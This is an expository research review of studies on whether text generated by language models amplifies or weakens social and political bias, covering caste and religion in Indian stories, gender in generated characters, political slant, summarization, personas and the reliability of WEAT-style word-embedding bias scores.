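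Generated text can make a group less visible while describing it more favorably. Sentences about Black people were more negative than in the original in only 39% of ChatGPT's articles, and the figure for women was about the same. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, similarly found less fear and disgust and more joy in news text from six models than in human-written news.

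A headline constrains a generator far less than a web page does. The mechanism can still have an effect in expansion, where the finished text can be more than twice as long as the extract. It has much less scope in rephrasing, and Fang and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to the size of its effect there.

### Slant from instruction tuning

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, used longer prompts and compared base models with instruction-tuned ones. They selected 2,100 news articles, 300 from each of seven subjects such as business, religion, guns and sport. Each article had a summary of up to 500 characters by a journalist or editor. From each summary, each of nine models wrote three articles of about 250 words, one in a left-wing style, one in a right-wing style and one with no political instruction, for a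 total of 56,700 articles.

Classifiers then estimated the probability that each article was right-wing or left-wing. The measure resembles the definition of amplification used here, except that it compares the new text with the full human article rather than with the summary in the prompt:

alignment = P(right) − P(left)

shift = alignment of generated article − alignment of human article

In Trhlik and Stenetorp's study, base models given no political instruction stayed near the center, leaning slightly left. Most of the instruction-tuned models moved clearly to the left, GPT-4 furthest, while the tuned version of Gemma remained mostly neutral. The tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral both shifted more than their base versions. Trhlik and Stenetorp sampled at temperature 1, so a low temperature cannot explain the shift. A more likely explanation is that tuning changed the models' probabilities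 themselves.

Political slant is hard to detect, and one of the classifiers was right only 59.8% of the time on a balanced test. Trhlik and Stenetorp reduced the problem by averaging two classifiers that erred in opposite directions, and by repeating the analysis with language models as judges, which gave much the same pattern.

Newer work also finds that generation can strengthen or add bias. *Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) examined 10,850 articles by seven models that were instructed to present a range of political opinions. The articles still leaned left, and neutral ones were rare even when the opinions supplied were balanced. Between 33% and 38% of the quotations reversed a supporter's view, although the instructions prohibited distortion. The models therefore changed what the prompt had stated, rather than only filling gaps. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) tested 27 systems on summarization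 and found that several large models framed the news more heavily than human writers did.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested something closer to rephrasing, with models producing their own versions of human-written texts. For one model, 16.6% of texts classified as against abortion were classified as in favor after rewriting, while only 1.7% changed in the other direction. The classifier may have misjudged some texts, but only very lopsided errors could produce such a gap. The same shift in a pretraining corpus would change its balance of opinion even though each document looked like an ordinary paraphrase.

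These studies measure political slant, which is not a social stereotype, so they cannot show that generation, for example, links women more closely to nursing. A shift to the left might even weaken some stereotypes, such as those about immigrants or gay people. But the studies do show that a generator can shift text on many subjects in the same direction, and that much of this shift comes from tuning, which also produces the politeness that makes generators look safe.

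### Gender in generated stories

Stories written without a source text show which details a model supplies on its own. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), ten models wrote the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. The prompt asked for the main character's full name, and the researchers inferred the character's sex from that name.

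Women were the main characters in about 65% to 80% or more of the stories, depending on the model. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Most of the lawyers were women, although men slightly outnumber women in that profession. GPT-2 XL, which predates intensive tuning, made 82% of its characters men. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected an older bias, although GPT-2 XL also differs from modern models in size and training data.

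The order of the occupations remained conventional. Chen and colleagues ranked them from most male to most female for each model and compared the rankings with US labor statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking for Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter open model, had a tau of 0.72 with the ratings and 0.62 with the labor data. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the labor data. This may be partly because the labor data groups jobs such as "writer" and "author" that the ratings keep apart.

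The stories thus combine a new bias with an old one. Much of the new bias would not appear in a WEAT score, because a shift toward "she" in every occupation would cancel out. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports a similar mixture in generated personas. Women were modestly overrepresented overall, but the share of housekeepers who were Hispanic was about 48 percentage points higher than in labor statistics.

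The new bias does not extend to every kind of story. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a line in which a bear, cat, pig or other animal says it must go to a place such as the river or the kitchen. The line does not indicate the animal's sex. Of 23,800 stories, 40.6% used masculine pronouns for the animal and only 2.2% feminine ones. The rest used "it" or "they", or no pronoun. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people continued almost the same line. They used masculine pronouns about as often (39.9%) but feminine ones far more often (13.4%).

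Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers have corrected stories about doctors and flight attendants but not stories about talking animals. They argue that neutral wording replaced mostly female characters. This matters for synthetic corpora that contain many children's stories. However, the survey's respondents were volunteers, many of them readers of a data journalism site, so they do not represent writers in general.

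Finkley and colleagues also ran most of the models at temperatures of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 and found no major effect on the characters' gender. The formula gives only small changes when a choice is already lopsided: an option with a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1 is chosen 98% of the time at 0.75 and 91% at 1.25. Most of the skew therefore seems to come from the models' probabilities, and a developer could not remove it simply by raising the temperature.

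*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) found no statistically significant gender gap in career essays that a model wrote from a neutral prompt, 400 about men and 400 about women. The researchers scored each essay for agency, meaning language that presents a person as assertive and in control. Essays about men scored 0.610 and essays about women 0.591. When the researchers deliberately biased the prompt, the difference rose from 0.019 to 0.343, so the test could detect a large bias.

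### Caste and religion in stories about India

The most extreme skews appear in stories set in India. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked for the participants' caste where relevant, and the researchers used the other half to study religion. They compared the results with official population figures.

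The analysis focused on the "General" castes, which fall outside India's affirmative-action categories and make up roughly a third of the population. In birth stories, the share of General castes exceeded their share of the state's population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In death stories, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were overrepresented in every state and for every ritual.

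The researchers also tried showing the model its previous stories and asking for "another" or "a different" one. This changed which castes appeared but did not reliably make the mix more representative. In birth stories from Rajasthan and Odisha, asking for another story left the General castes underrepresented, while in Uttar Pradesh they remained heavily overrepresented. The Hindu majority also remained overrepresented almost everywhere. Asking for variety may also have encouraged errors, since 18.2% of the caste names in the Odisha stories did not exist, as far as the researchers could tell.

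Seth and colleagues describe the pattern as "winner-takes-all", in which a group with a small lead in the training text ends up with nearly all the stories. They attribute this to models favoring likely text. But they used the default temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged during sampling. If the model exaggerated a small lead, it must have learned to do so in training.

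The lead may also have been large in the training data already. Seth and colleagues could not examine GPT-4 Turbo's training data, and census figures are a poor substitute because upper-caste Hindus may be far more prominent in English text than in the population. They point out that plenty of digitized text is by and about Muslims, which makes a complete absence from the stories hard to explain. This is a reasonable argument that the model exaggerates the lead somewhat, but it does not show by how much. The stories also came from a few prompts repeated a hundred times, whereas a pretraining pipeline starts from a different web page each time, which adds some variety.

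One result runs against the usual stereotype. Marriages between castes were much more common in the stories than in real life, where many families still oppose them. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model chooses the bride's caste and the groom's separately. If each group i has a share p_i, the expected rate of mixed marriages is then

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)

With the paper's national shares, leaving out tribal groups, this comes to about two thirds of all marriages. The formula roughly matched the stories. Stories in which caste is no barrier to marriage are false as a description of India, though many readers will welcome them. A model trained on them would learn little about the barrier.

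*Measuring South Asian Biases in Large Language Models* (Rinki, Raj and colleagues, 2025) examines what a generator adds when the prompt already specifies a character's identity. The researchers used mT0-xxl, an older multilingual model, to write stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies in Hindi and nine other South Asian languages. The prompts covered 48 combinations of religion, sex, marital status and number of children. They translated the output into English and searched it for 923 words that the literature links to South Asian social expectations, giving more weight to words that were frequent for one identity and rare for others.

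The stories portrayed married people more favorably. "Love" and "happy" stood out for married Hindu men, "lonely" for single men, "fight" for divorced men and "isolate" for single Muslim mothers. The to-do lists showed the widest gap between the sexes, with an average score of 0.307 for women and 0.043 for men in the group of languages that includes Hindi. Telling the model to remove bias did not significantly improve the results in that group. Without comparable stories by people, it is unclear from these scores whether the model exaggerates such expectations or repeats them at their usual strength. Some of the words would also be natural in any account of family life.

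### Caste in names and rewritten biographies

The caste results for BhashaKritika suggested that the generators used common upper-caste surnames for people in many kinds of examples. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias*, a July 2026 chatbot audit by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, supports that idea. Grok, Gemini and Claude each completed sentences such as "the most intelligent engineer in the office is". All three gave surnames associated with dominant castes, such as Sharma, and none gave a Dalit surname (Dalits are the castes that Indian society once treated as untouchable).

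Grok gave the name Ramesh Valmiki to a person doing manual scavenging, the outlawed but persisting practice of removing human waste by hand. Valmiki and Sharma are both on the lists that Manoj and colleagues used to measure caste bias, so generated text with these choices would directly raise the bias score. However, Gemini and Claude gave the less specific names Kabir Verma and Ramesh Kumar, and both Gemini and Grok named a sewage cleaner Rajesh Kumar.

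The audit also compared stories about successful entrepreneurs. Gemini described a woman with the Dalit surname Kamble as the founder of a sustainable packaging company that created opportunities for marginalized women, and a woman with the surname Sharma as the founder of a health technology company with venture capital and several awards. Neither story contains an insult, but a corpus of such stories would associate Kamble with overcoming hardship and Sharma with technology and money.

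Another part of the audit gave the models the full text in the prompt, as rephrasing does. When Gemini polished an email that opened by introducing "a Dalit researcher", it removed the word "Dalit". It also changed a "Dalit doctor" into a resident treating "marginalized communities". Claude kept the word in one biography and dropped it from another, while Grok was more likely to keep it. The audit gives no sample sizes, so these examples do not show how often such deletions happen.

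If such omissions are common, they would weaken the case for polite rewriting. A biography of a Dalit doctor puts the word "Dalit" near words for medicine and achievement. Such passages help to offset the many that put it near words for poverty and dirty work. A generator that drops the word from a professional biography as unsuitable, but keeps it in a text about sanitation, would strengthen the stereotype by removing the evidence against it.

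## The case that the outcome depends on style and closeness to the source

The same generator can remove an insult under one prompt and add a stereotyped character under another. On the third view, the effect of generation on bias therefore depends on how much of the finished text comes from the generator rather than the source text, and on which stereotypes the requested form brings up. A textbook chapter on irrigation may not need any named people, while a story about irrigation needs a farmer and probably a family.

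A simple formula separates the two influences. Suppose a share n of the generated text is new and the rest comes from the seed, and let M be the bias score of the new part. If bias scores averaged out neatly, which WEAT scores do only roughly, then

B(G) − B(S) ≈ n × (M − B(S))

The share of new text sets the size of the change, and the direction depends on whether that text is more or less biased than the seeds. Suppose the seeds score 0.40 for some stereotype, and the generator's additions score 0.60 in stories and 0.20 in textbooks. If 64% of the text is new, stories raise the score by 0.13 and textbooks lower it by the same amount. If only 6% is new, both changes shrink to about 0.01. Staying close to the source therefore limits change in either direction, but it does not guarantee a low score, because a faithful paraphrase of a hateful page is still hateful.

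### Bias in seven styles of Hindi text

Manoj and colleagues separately scored seven styles of Hindi text in BhashaKritika, using a million documents for each. The table gives the effect size, with the WEAT score in parentheses. A positive gender figure means career words are associated more with men and family words more with women. A positive region figure means groups such as Biharis, Assamese and the Gond people are associated more with words like "illiterate", and groups such as Delhi residents and Gujaratis more with words like "educated".

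| Style | Caste | Gender | Skin color | Region | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | 1.00 (0.83) | 1.06 (0.35) | 1.51 (1.00) | 0.25 (0.16) | 1.39 (1.02) |
| Persona | 1.09 (0.67) | 1.15 (0.40) | 1.11 (0.64) | 0.63 (0.47) | 0.67 (0.36) |
| Reddit post | 1.00 (0.70) | 1.21 (0.58) | 0.89 (0.50) | 0.34 (0.20) | 1.24 (0.72) |
| Story | 1.00 (0.52) | 1.58 (0.73) | 1.06 (0.56) | 0.49 (0.26) | 0.91 (0.58) |
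| Textbook | 0.73 (0.59) | 1.17 (0.39) | 1.46 (1.00) | 0.19 (0.13) | 1.30 (1.01) |
| Translation | 0.87 (0.42) | 1.21 (0.51) | 1.01 (0.41) | −0.13 (−0.05) | 0.71 (0.32) |
| How-to article | 0.56 (0.33) | 0.92 (0.23) | 1.28 (0.74) | 0.32 (0.19) | 1.73 (0.91) |

No style is the most or least biased on all five dimensions. How-to articles have the lowest effect sizes for gender and caste but the highest for religion. Persona text has the lowest for religion but the highest for caste and region. The effect size for gender is highest in stories, and the one for skin color is highest in blog posts. The simple average over the five dimensions is between 0.93 and 1.04 for six of the seven styles and 0.73 for translation. Among those six, changing the style seems to shift bias between dimensions more than it changes the total.

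The differences between styles are large compared with the measured effect of generation. For religion, the highest and lowest effect sizes among the styles are 1.06 apart, while the effect size fell by only 0.29 from the Hindi source pages to the text generated from them. For caste and skin color, the gap between styles is also larger than the fall from source to generated text.

Some of the smaller differences between styles are probably noise. Across their experiments, Manoj and colleagues report religion effect sizes for three samples of Hindi textbook text, and these range from 1.14 to 1.34, so a difference of 0.2 can arise within a single style. The caste effect size is highest in persona text (1.09), but three other styles are at 1.00, and that gap is too small to mean much. The difference between blog posts and textbooks on skin color is also very small.

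The ranking of styles also depends on the measure. How-to articles have the highest effect size for religion, but blog posts and textbooks have higher WEAT scores. A large number of tutorials on Hindu worship could produce this effect size without any hostility toward Muslims, by placing Hindu terms near words such as "sacred" and "spiritual". For caste, persona text ranks first on effect size but third on WEAT score. Gender bias in stories is the only result that leads by more than 0.2 on effect size and also ranks first on WEAT score.

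That peak fits the third view well, since a story needs characters, while a tutorial can address the reader throughout. However, the Hindi word lists account for part of the gender bias in every style. The nine family words include "housewife" and "motherhood", which would appear near female terms in almost any corpus. One of the ten male and female pairs is the pronoun *vah*, which means both "he" and "she" and so cancels out. Another is *uska* and *uski*, which both mean "his" or "her". The choice between them depends on the grammatical gender of the thing owned, so "her office" uses the masculine *uska* and "his kitchen" uses the feminine *uski*. If stories contain more possessives than tutorials, grammar may explain some of the gap between the two styles.

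### Seeds, topics and generators behind the seven styles

Manoj and colleagues give no matching seed scores for the seven styles, so the table ranks the styles by how biased the finished text is but does not show whether any of them amplified or reduced the bias in its seeds.

The seed figures for religion in the separate comparison (an effect size of 1.43 and a WEAT score of 1.35) belong to textbook text, so they are not a safe baseline for how-to articles. Against those figures, how-to articles would show amplification on effect size (1.73) but dampening on the WEAT score (0.91).

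If two styles shared the same seeds, the missing seed score would not matter for comparing them, because it cancels out:

[B(G₁) − B(S)] − [B(G₂) − B(S)] = B(G₁) − B(G₂)

Manoj and colleagues do not say whether the styles shared seeds, but the seeds for blog posts, Reddit posts, stories, how-to articles and the two main textbook prompts average 152 to 154 words, which suggests they came from the same pool. For these five styles, a higher figure may well mean more amplification or less dampening. This reasoning does not apply to persona text, which mostly starts from a description of a person, or to translation.

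The translated text differs from the other styles in almost every respect. Its source, Cosmopedia, is itself synthetic, and the Hindi comes from a specialized translation model, Sarvam-Translate, rather than the generators behind the other styles. Manoj and colleagues take the reversed region score as a sign of mitigation. A simpler explanation is that textbooks and stories written in English for a general audience rarely mention Biharis or the Gond. An effect size of −0.13 is close to zero, and such a corpus could easily produce it.

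Persona text is at the other end of the region column, perhaps because its prompts require Indian customs and examples. It is therefore likely to mention region and caste more often than a blog post about mobile phones. The difference between persona text and translation may reflect how Indian the subject matter is rather than the form of the text.

*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) shows that a difference in topics can make a summarizer that ignores gender score as more biased than a sexist one. The paper tests two artificial summarizers that copy sentences from news articles. The first copies more sentences from sports articles than from family articles, regardless of gender. The second copies sentences with many male words from sports articles and sentences with many female words from family articles. The bias score compares the balance of male and female words in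 the summaries with the balance in the articles. The first summarizer scored 0.14 and the second 0.10, because sports articles are mostly about men and the first used more of them. Similarly, a style that turns more seeds into articles about religion or family life could change its bias score without treating any group differently.

A better test would have the same generator write in every style from the same seeds, and would score the seeds too. It would need several samples per style to show how much of each difference is noise.

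### How much of the text is new

Average lengths give a lower limit for the share of new text, n, in the formula. English web extracts in BhashaKritika average 150 words, and the documents generated from them average 414. Even if every word of the extract survived in some form, at least 64% of the document would be new. Persona descriptions average 34 words and the articles generated from them average 242, so at least 86% of the text is new. Translation increases the average length from 540 words to 572, but this 6% increase probably reflects differences between English and Indian languages rather than added content.

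The true shares for web extracts are probably higher, because the prompts allow the generator to ignore most of the extract. Length also doesn't measure what the generator adds. Blog posts are about 2.0 times as long as their seeds and stories 1.9 to 2.4 times, yet the gender effect size is 1.06 for blog posts and 1.58 for stories. How-to articles are the longest relative to their seeds of any web-based style (3.45 times) and have the lowest gender bias. If only closeness mattered, how-to articles should have changed most and the two shorter styles should have changed by similar amounts. The comparison of stories with blog posts therefore supports the third view's claim about style more than its claim about closeness.

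Personas are invented in two stages. Manoj and colleagues had a model turn about 20 million personas from PersonaHub into 163 million Indian ones. The prompt instructed the model to adopt the original persona's "potential biases" and to stay gender-neutral. A model can do both by describing a nurse without giving the nurse's sex while still reflecting the original persona's opinions about nurses.

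The neutral description also leaves the persona's sex open until the generator writes the article, where Hindi verb endings usually force it to specify one. The gender effect size for persona text is 1.15, higher than for blog posts or how-to articles, so neutral descriptions did not lead to neutral articles. We cannot tell whether the instruction helped without a version that omitted it.

### Faithful summaries and invented names

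Summarization tests closeness more cleanly because the source limits what the model can write about. Steen and Markert made 20 versions of each of 683 newswire articles, 13,660 in all, changing first names, pronouns and titles to vary which people were male and which were female. Only these gender cues changed, so any consistent difference in the summaries must come from them.

They tested seven models: two versions each of BART and Pegasus, which are built for summarization, and three sizes of the chatbot model Llama 2. To measure whether the models left out one sex more often, they compared the odds that a person in the article would appear in the summary. If p₁ is the probability for the favored sex and p₂ the probability for the other, then

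inclusion bias = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − 1

All seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.04, where zero means equal odds. When the researchers told one Llama 2 model to focus on women, its score rose to 0.71, so the test could detect a strong preference. A similar experiment using names associated with Black and white Americans also found little bias, except in one version of BART, which included people with Black-associated names more often.

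By contrast, among people who appeared in a summary but not in the article, 81% to 94% of those whose sex the researchers could identify were men, depending on the model. The closeness hypothesis predicts this pattern of little bias in what the model takes from the source and a strong skew in what it adds.

However, most of the names the models added belonged to real people, not to fictional characters like those a story prompt requires. Many were politicians of the period, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Erich Honecker, and sometimes a model restored the original name that the researchers had replaced. BART and Pegasus also credited articles to real CNN or BBC contributors, most of them men. The male skew therefore comes largely from memorized news, not from a general tendency to imagine men. The additions were also rare. The medium-sized Llama 2 model added 580 names of identifiable sex,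 about one for every 24 summaries.

One model also added a stereotype to people who did appear in the article. A version of BART described women appointed to powerful positions as the "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, but used "first man" once and "first male" never. Steen and Markert call this markedness, which means presenting one group as the norm and drawing attention to another as an exception. In *Marked Personas* (2023), Cheng and colleagues studied the same phenomenon in personas written by models. A measure that only counts men and women would not detect it.

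News articles may be an easy case, since they usually put the most important points first and a summarizer can do well by following that order. But *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that models summarizing life interviews emphasized work for Black women and leisure for white women. The models also identified self-awareness as a value less often for Black men. Larger models did not necessarily do better, and some seemed to add more bias when interpreting the interviews. Real life stories differ in content as well as in who tells them, so the cause is harder to isolate than in an experiment that only swaps names. Still, the result suggests that even a short summary can be biased when the model has to decide what mattered in someone's life.

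In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) developed a way to distinguish bias copied from the source from bias added by the model within one document. They had ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, write reference letters from biographies, then used another model to check whether the biography supported each sentence. They compared the unsupported sentences with the full letter for formality, positive tone and language that presents the candidate as a leader. They found significant gender bias in the letters. In an example written from little more than a name, age and sex, ChatGPT called Kelly a "well-liked member" of her community and Joseph a "natural leader".

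The same method could show which sentences of a synthetic textbook or blog post carry its bias. The published comparison sets the unsupported sentences against the full letter, which also contains them, and this makes any difference look smaller. Comparing the unsupported sentences with only the supported ones would be more sensitive.

### Personas with more or less invented detail

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, varied the amount of model-written detail directly. They drew 1,000 people per US state from census data, with only each person's age, sex, race and state. Six open models then expanded these profiles in three ways:

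- One version added facts such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed categories.
- A longer version also added open-ended details such as political affiliation and leisure interests.
- The freest version was a narrative description with no template.

The researchers then had language models answer survey questions and vote as each persona. The more invented detail the personas contained, the further the simulated votes moved from the real results and toward the Democrats. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the narrative personas and voted as them, the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulated 2024 election. These personas also preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Prompting for neutrality made no substantial difference.

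The narrative descriptions were more positive in tone than the bare profiles and included little about hardship. A generator that describes everyone as having a loving family and a proud heritage may weaken hostile stereotypes, but it also leaves out much of the variety in people's lives.

This experiment comes closest to testing whether bias grows with n, because the starting population stayed the same. But the kind of detail changed along with the amount. Political affiliation almost determines a vote, so adding it could shift an election far more than adding the same number of words about someone's job. The study also measured political opinions through another model's answers and did not measure social stereotypes in the persona text.

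More detail can help if it comes from real people. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that longer and more realistic profiles brought simulated personality scores closer to human ones, while changes to the prompt had little effect. The two studies are compatible if who supplied the detail matters more than how much there is.

In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model invents less when it has more source material. They generated first-person life stories from people's posts on the social network Bluesky, then split 250 of the stories into individual claims and checked each claim against the posts. When the model had fewer than 20 posts, 42% of its claims had no support in them. That figure fell to 25% with 100 to 200 posts and barely changed with more.

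The personas based on posts also gave more even results across social groups. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared simulated survey answers with real ones and calculated the difference in error between the best- and worst-simulated groups. For gender, this gap was 0.17 with the personas based on posts and 0.22 with personas not based on real people. The personas based on posts had the smaller gap in four of the five demographic categories. However, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote them and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the others, so some of the improvement may come from the change of model.

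Real source material does not control the tone of the finished text either. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a system that bases personas of people with Down syndrome on published accounts of their lives. In interviews, ten caregivers and professionals said stereotypes could come from the tone of the model's output, as well as from its training data and the design of the interface. People with Down syndrome are often stereotyped as always cheerful and affectionate, so friendly wording can reinforce the stereotype.

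At the opposite extreme, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave models no demographic information. Each prompt contained one set of answers to a 24-question personality test, and the model had to describe the person who gave them, including their sex, race and religion. Five models each did this for the same 826 sets of answers. The researchers then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behavior. The table gives percentages of the generated personas.

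| Generator | Women | Men | Non-binary | White | Non-binary, highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 44.8 | 29.2 | 99.0 | 88.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 62.0 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

With identical prompts, one model described only men and another mostly women. The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the process ten times, so the differences between generators are stable. They are also large enough that a finding about gender from one generator may not apply to another.

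The last column shows a stereotype that appears only with certain input. GPT-4o and Claude made nearly all of the personas non-binary when the questionnaire answers suggested an antisocial personality. The questionnaire doesn't mention gender identity, so the association must come from the models. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism with LGBTQ+ identity, and they warn that the models may be treating these identities as a disorder. Claude's ordinary output gives little sign of this stereotype, since only 3.2% of its original personas were non-binary.

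These figures also suggest that mixing text from several generators would cancel out some of their individual biases but not others. An equal mixture of the five sets of original personas would be fairly balanced by gender, at about 45% women, even though none of the five models is. But it would be about 90% white and only 0.2% Black, because the models' racial biases are mostly in the same direction.

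## Can bias scores of two corpora be compared?

The main evidence that generation weakens stereotypes is that text generated from Hindi web pages has lower WEAT scores than the pages themselves. Weaker stereotypes would lower the score, but so could a different sample, a fault in the word lists or a change in how often the listed words occur.

### Three scores for one kind of text

The three religion effect sizes that Manoj and colleagues report for generated Hindi textbook text differ by up to 0.20. The reported fall from the source was 0.29, and the fall from reversing the stereotype was only 0.05. With either of the other two samples, the fall from the source would have been 0.13 or 0.09. All three scores are below the source's 1.43, so the direction of the change is the same for every sample, but its size varies.

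These measurements come from different samples of text, so some of the range may reflect real differences in content. The sample for the ranking of styles, for example, drew equally on several sources. Such differences are hard to separate from noise because the bias results include no significance test, confidence interval or repeated training of the word vectors.

The published word values help with two of the samples. The last two columns below are sums of those values.

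| Hindi textbook text | Effect size | WEAT score | Hostile words with Islam | Favorable words with Hinduism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source pages | 1.43 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Generated, for the comparison with the source | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Generated, before the reversal trial | 1.34 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Generated, for the ranking of styles | 1.30 | 1.01 | not published | not published |

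In both generated samples, the link between hostile words and Islam is about half as strong as in the source pages. The favorable words account for the difference between the two samples, and in one of them they lean toward Hinduism more than in the source. The word "religious" leans slightly toward Islam in one sample and toward Hinduism in the other. The drop in open hostility therefore looks fairly stable, but the overall score depends on the choice of textbooks.

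Random variation in training the vectors is probably a smaller problem. In the reversal trial, Manoj and colleagues replaced a few hundred passages and trained new vectors, and no word's value moved by more than 0.023, whereas "extremist" fell by 0.10 between the source and the generated text. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 sets of vectors for each method on each of three English corpora, changing only the random starting point, and found that the gender scores of most words were acceptably consistent. Very unreliable words were rare, but about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among the 10,000 most frequent words. This is a reason to trust the value for "temple" more than the value for Musahar, a much less common caste name on the Hindi lists. They also found that three common formulas for scoring a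 word's bias often disagreed, even with the same vectors.

### What the word lists build in

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered the word lists from earlier bias studies and found that the lists contain social biases, which can affect the measurements. According to *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), which tried to reproduce their work, Antoniak and Mimno traced unstable results to the choice of words, the order and pairing of the words, and how similar the words are in meaning. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) give an extreme example with one word per list. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" with the gender words "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female with "man" and "woman".

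Some faults in the Hindi lists of Manoj and colleagues affect every corpus equally and so do little harm to comparisons. The pronoun *vah* is one of the ten words on both gender lists, which makes every gender score exactly 10% too small and leaves the effect size unchanged. A worse error is in the region test, where *adivasi*, a term for India's tribal peoples, is listed both as a marginalized group and as a derogatory word. A word always has a similarity of 1 to itself, so in lists of ten this match adds 0.10 to the WEAT score, which for textbooks is 0.13 in total. Replacing the word would lower the score by a little less than 0.10, because any replacement would have some similarity too.

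The caste lists have a fault that does change the comparison, because they count terms for social status as pleasant or unpleasant words. The unpleasant list has three, including "untouchable" and "backward caste", and the pleasant list also has three: "upper class", "pandit" and "Kshatriya" (the traditional warrior castes). When a factual account of discrimination uses the unpleasant terms alongside the names of marginalized castes, the test scores this as prejudice.

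In the source pages, these six words contribute 0.48 of the caste score of 0.84. Without them, the score falls from 0.36 in the source to 0.13 in the generated text, a drop of 64% rather than the published 36%. These figures are again sums of rounded word values. Here the faulty list made the improvement look smaller than it was, so correcting the lists would not necessarily weaken the evidence for dampening.

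Word lists must also suit the grammar of the language. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found that the Spanish version of WEAT used mostly feminine nouns for both science and art. Nouns of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, regardless of what people think about women and science. The researchers replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form. The Hindi gender lists contain no verbs, so they miss gendered verb endings.

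### Word frequency, corpus size and topic

WEAT scores respond to real patterns in text. B, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Casteism in India, but Not Racism*, found gender and caste bias in Hindi and Tamil word vectors, in line with common stereotypes. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, cite an earlier study in which the gender scores of occupations in historical texts tracked the share of workers who were women. But the scores also respond to how often words occur, which a generator can easily change.

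The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(w, x) = (w · x) / (|w| × |x|)

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that, under idealized conditions, the dot product of two word vectors reflects how strongly the words go together, while a vector's length depends on how frequent its word is. Suppose "teacher" goes equally well with "temple" and "mosque" and has a dot product of 2 with each. The vector for "teacher" has length 2, the one for "mosque" has length 4, and the one for "temple", a more frequent word, has length 5. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of its two vectors gives a cosine of 0.20 with "temple" and 0.25 with "mosque", so a neutral word seems to lean toward "mosque". WEAT therefore assumes that the two lists being compared are equally frequent in the corpus. The proof covers word2vec and GloVe, two standard ways of training vectors,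 but does not directly cover FastText, the variant of word2vec that Manoj and colleagues used.

To show that word frequency affects bias scores, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled the words in English Wikipedia. This kept each word's frequency the same but removed any meaningful context. Frequent words still scored as male with both word2vec and GloVe. The researchers suspect this is because male terms are more common. In their copy of Wikipedia, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million.

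*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) is the closest parallel to comparing seeds with generated text. The researchers calculated separate WEAT scores for tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas, using names typical of Black and White Americans. Areas with higher anti-Black scores also tended to show more implicit bias in a psychological test (correlation 0.23). When the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, the association shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Their explanation is that people use negative words less often than positive ones and training tends to place words of similar frequency near each other, so rare names end up closer to negative words.

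If the same thing happens in Hindi, a generator could lower the score for religion by mentioning mosques more often, or raise it by mentioning them less, without describing them any differently. Manoj and colleagues do not report how often the listed words appear in the source or the generated text, so we cannot tell how much this affected the scores.

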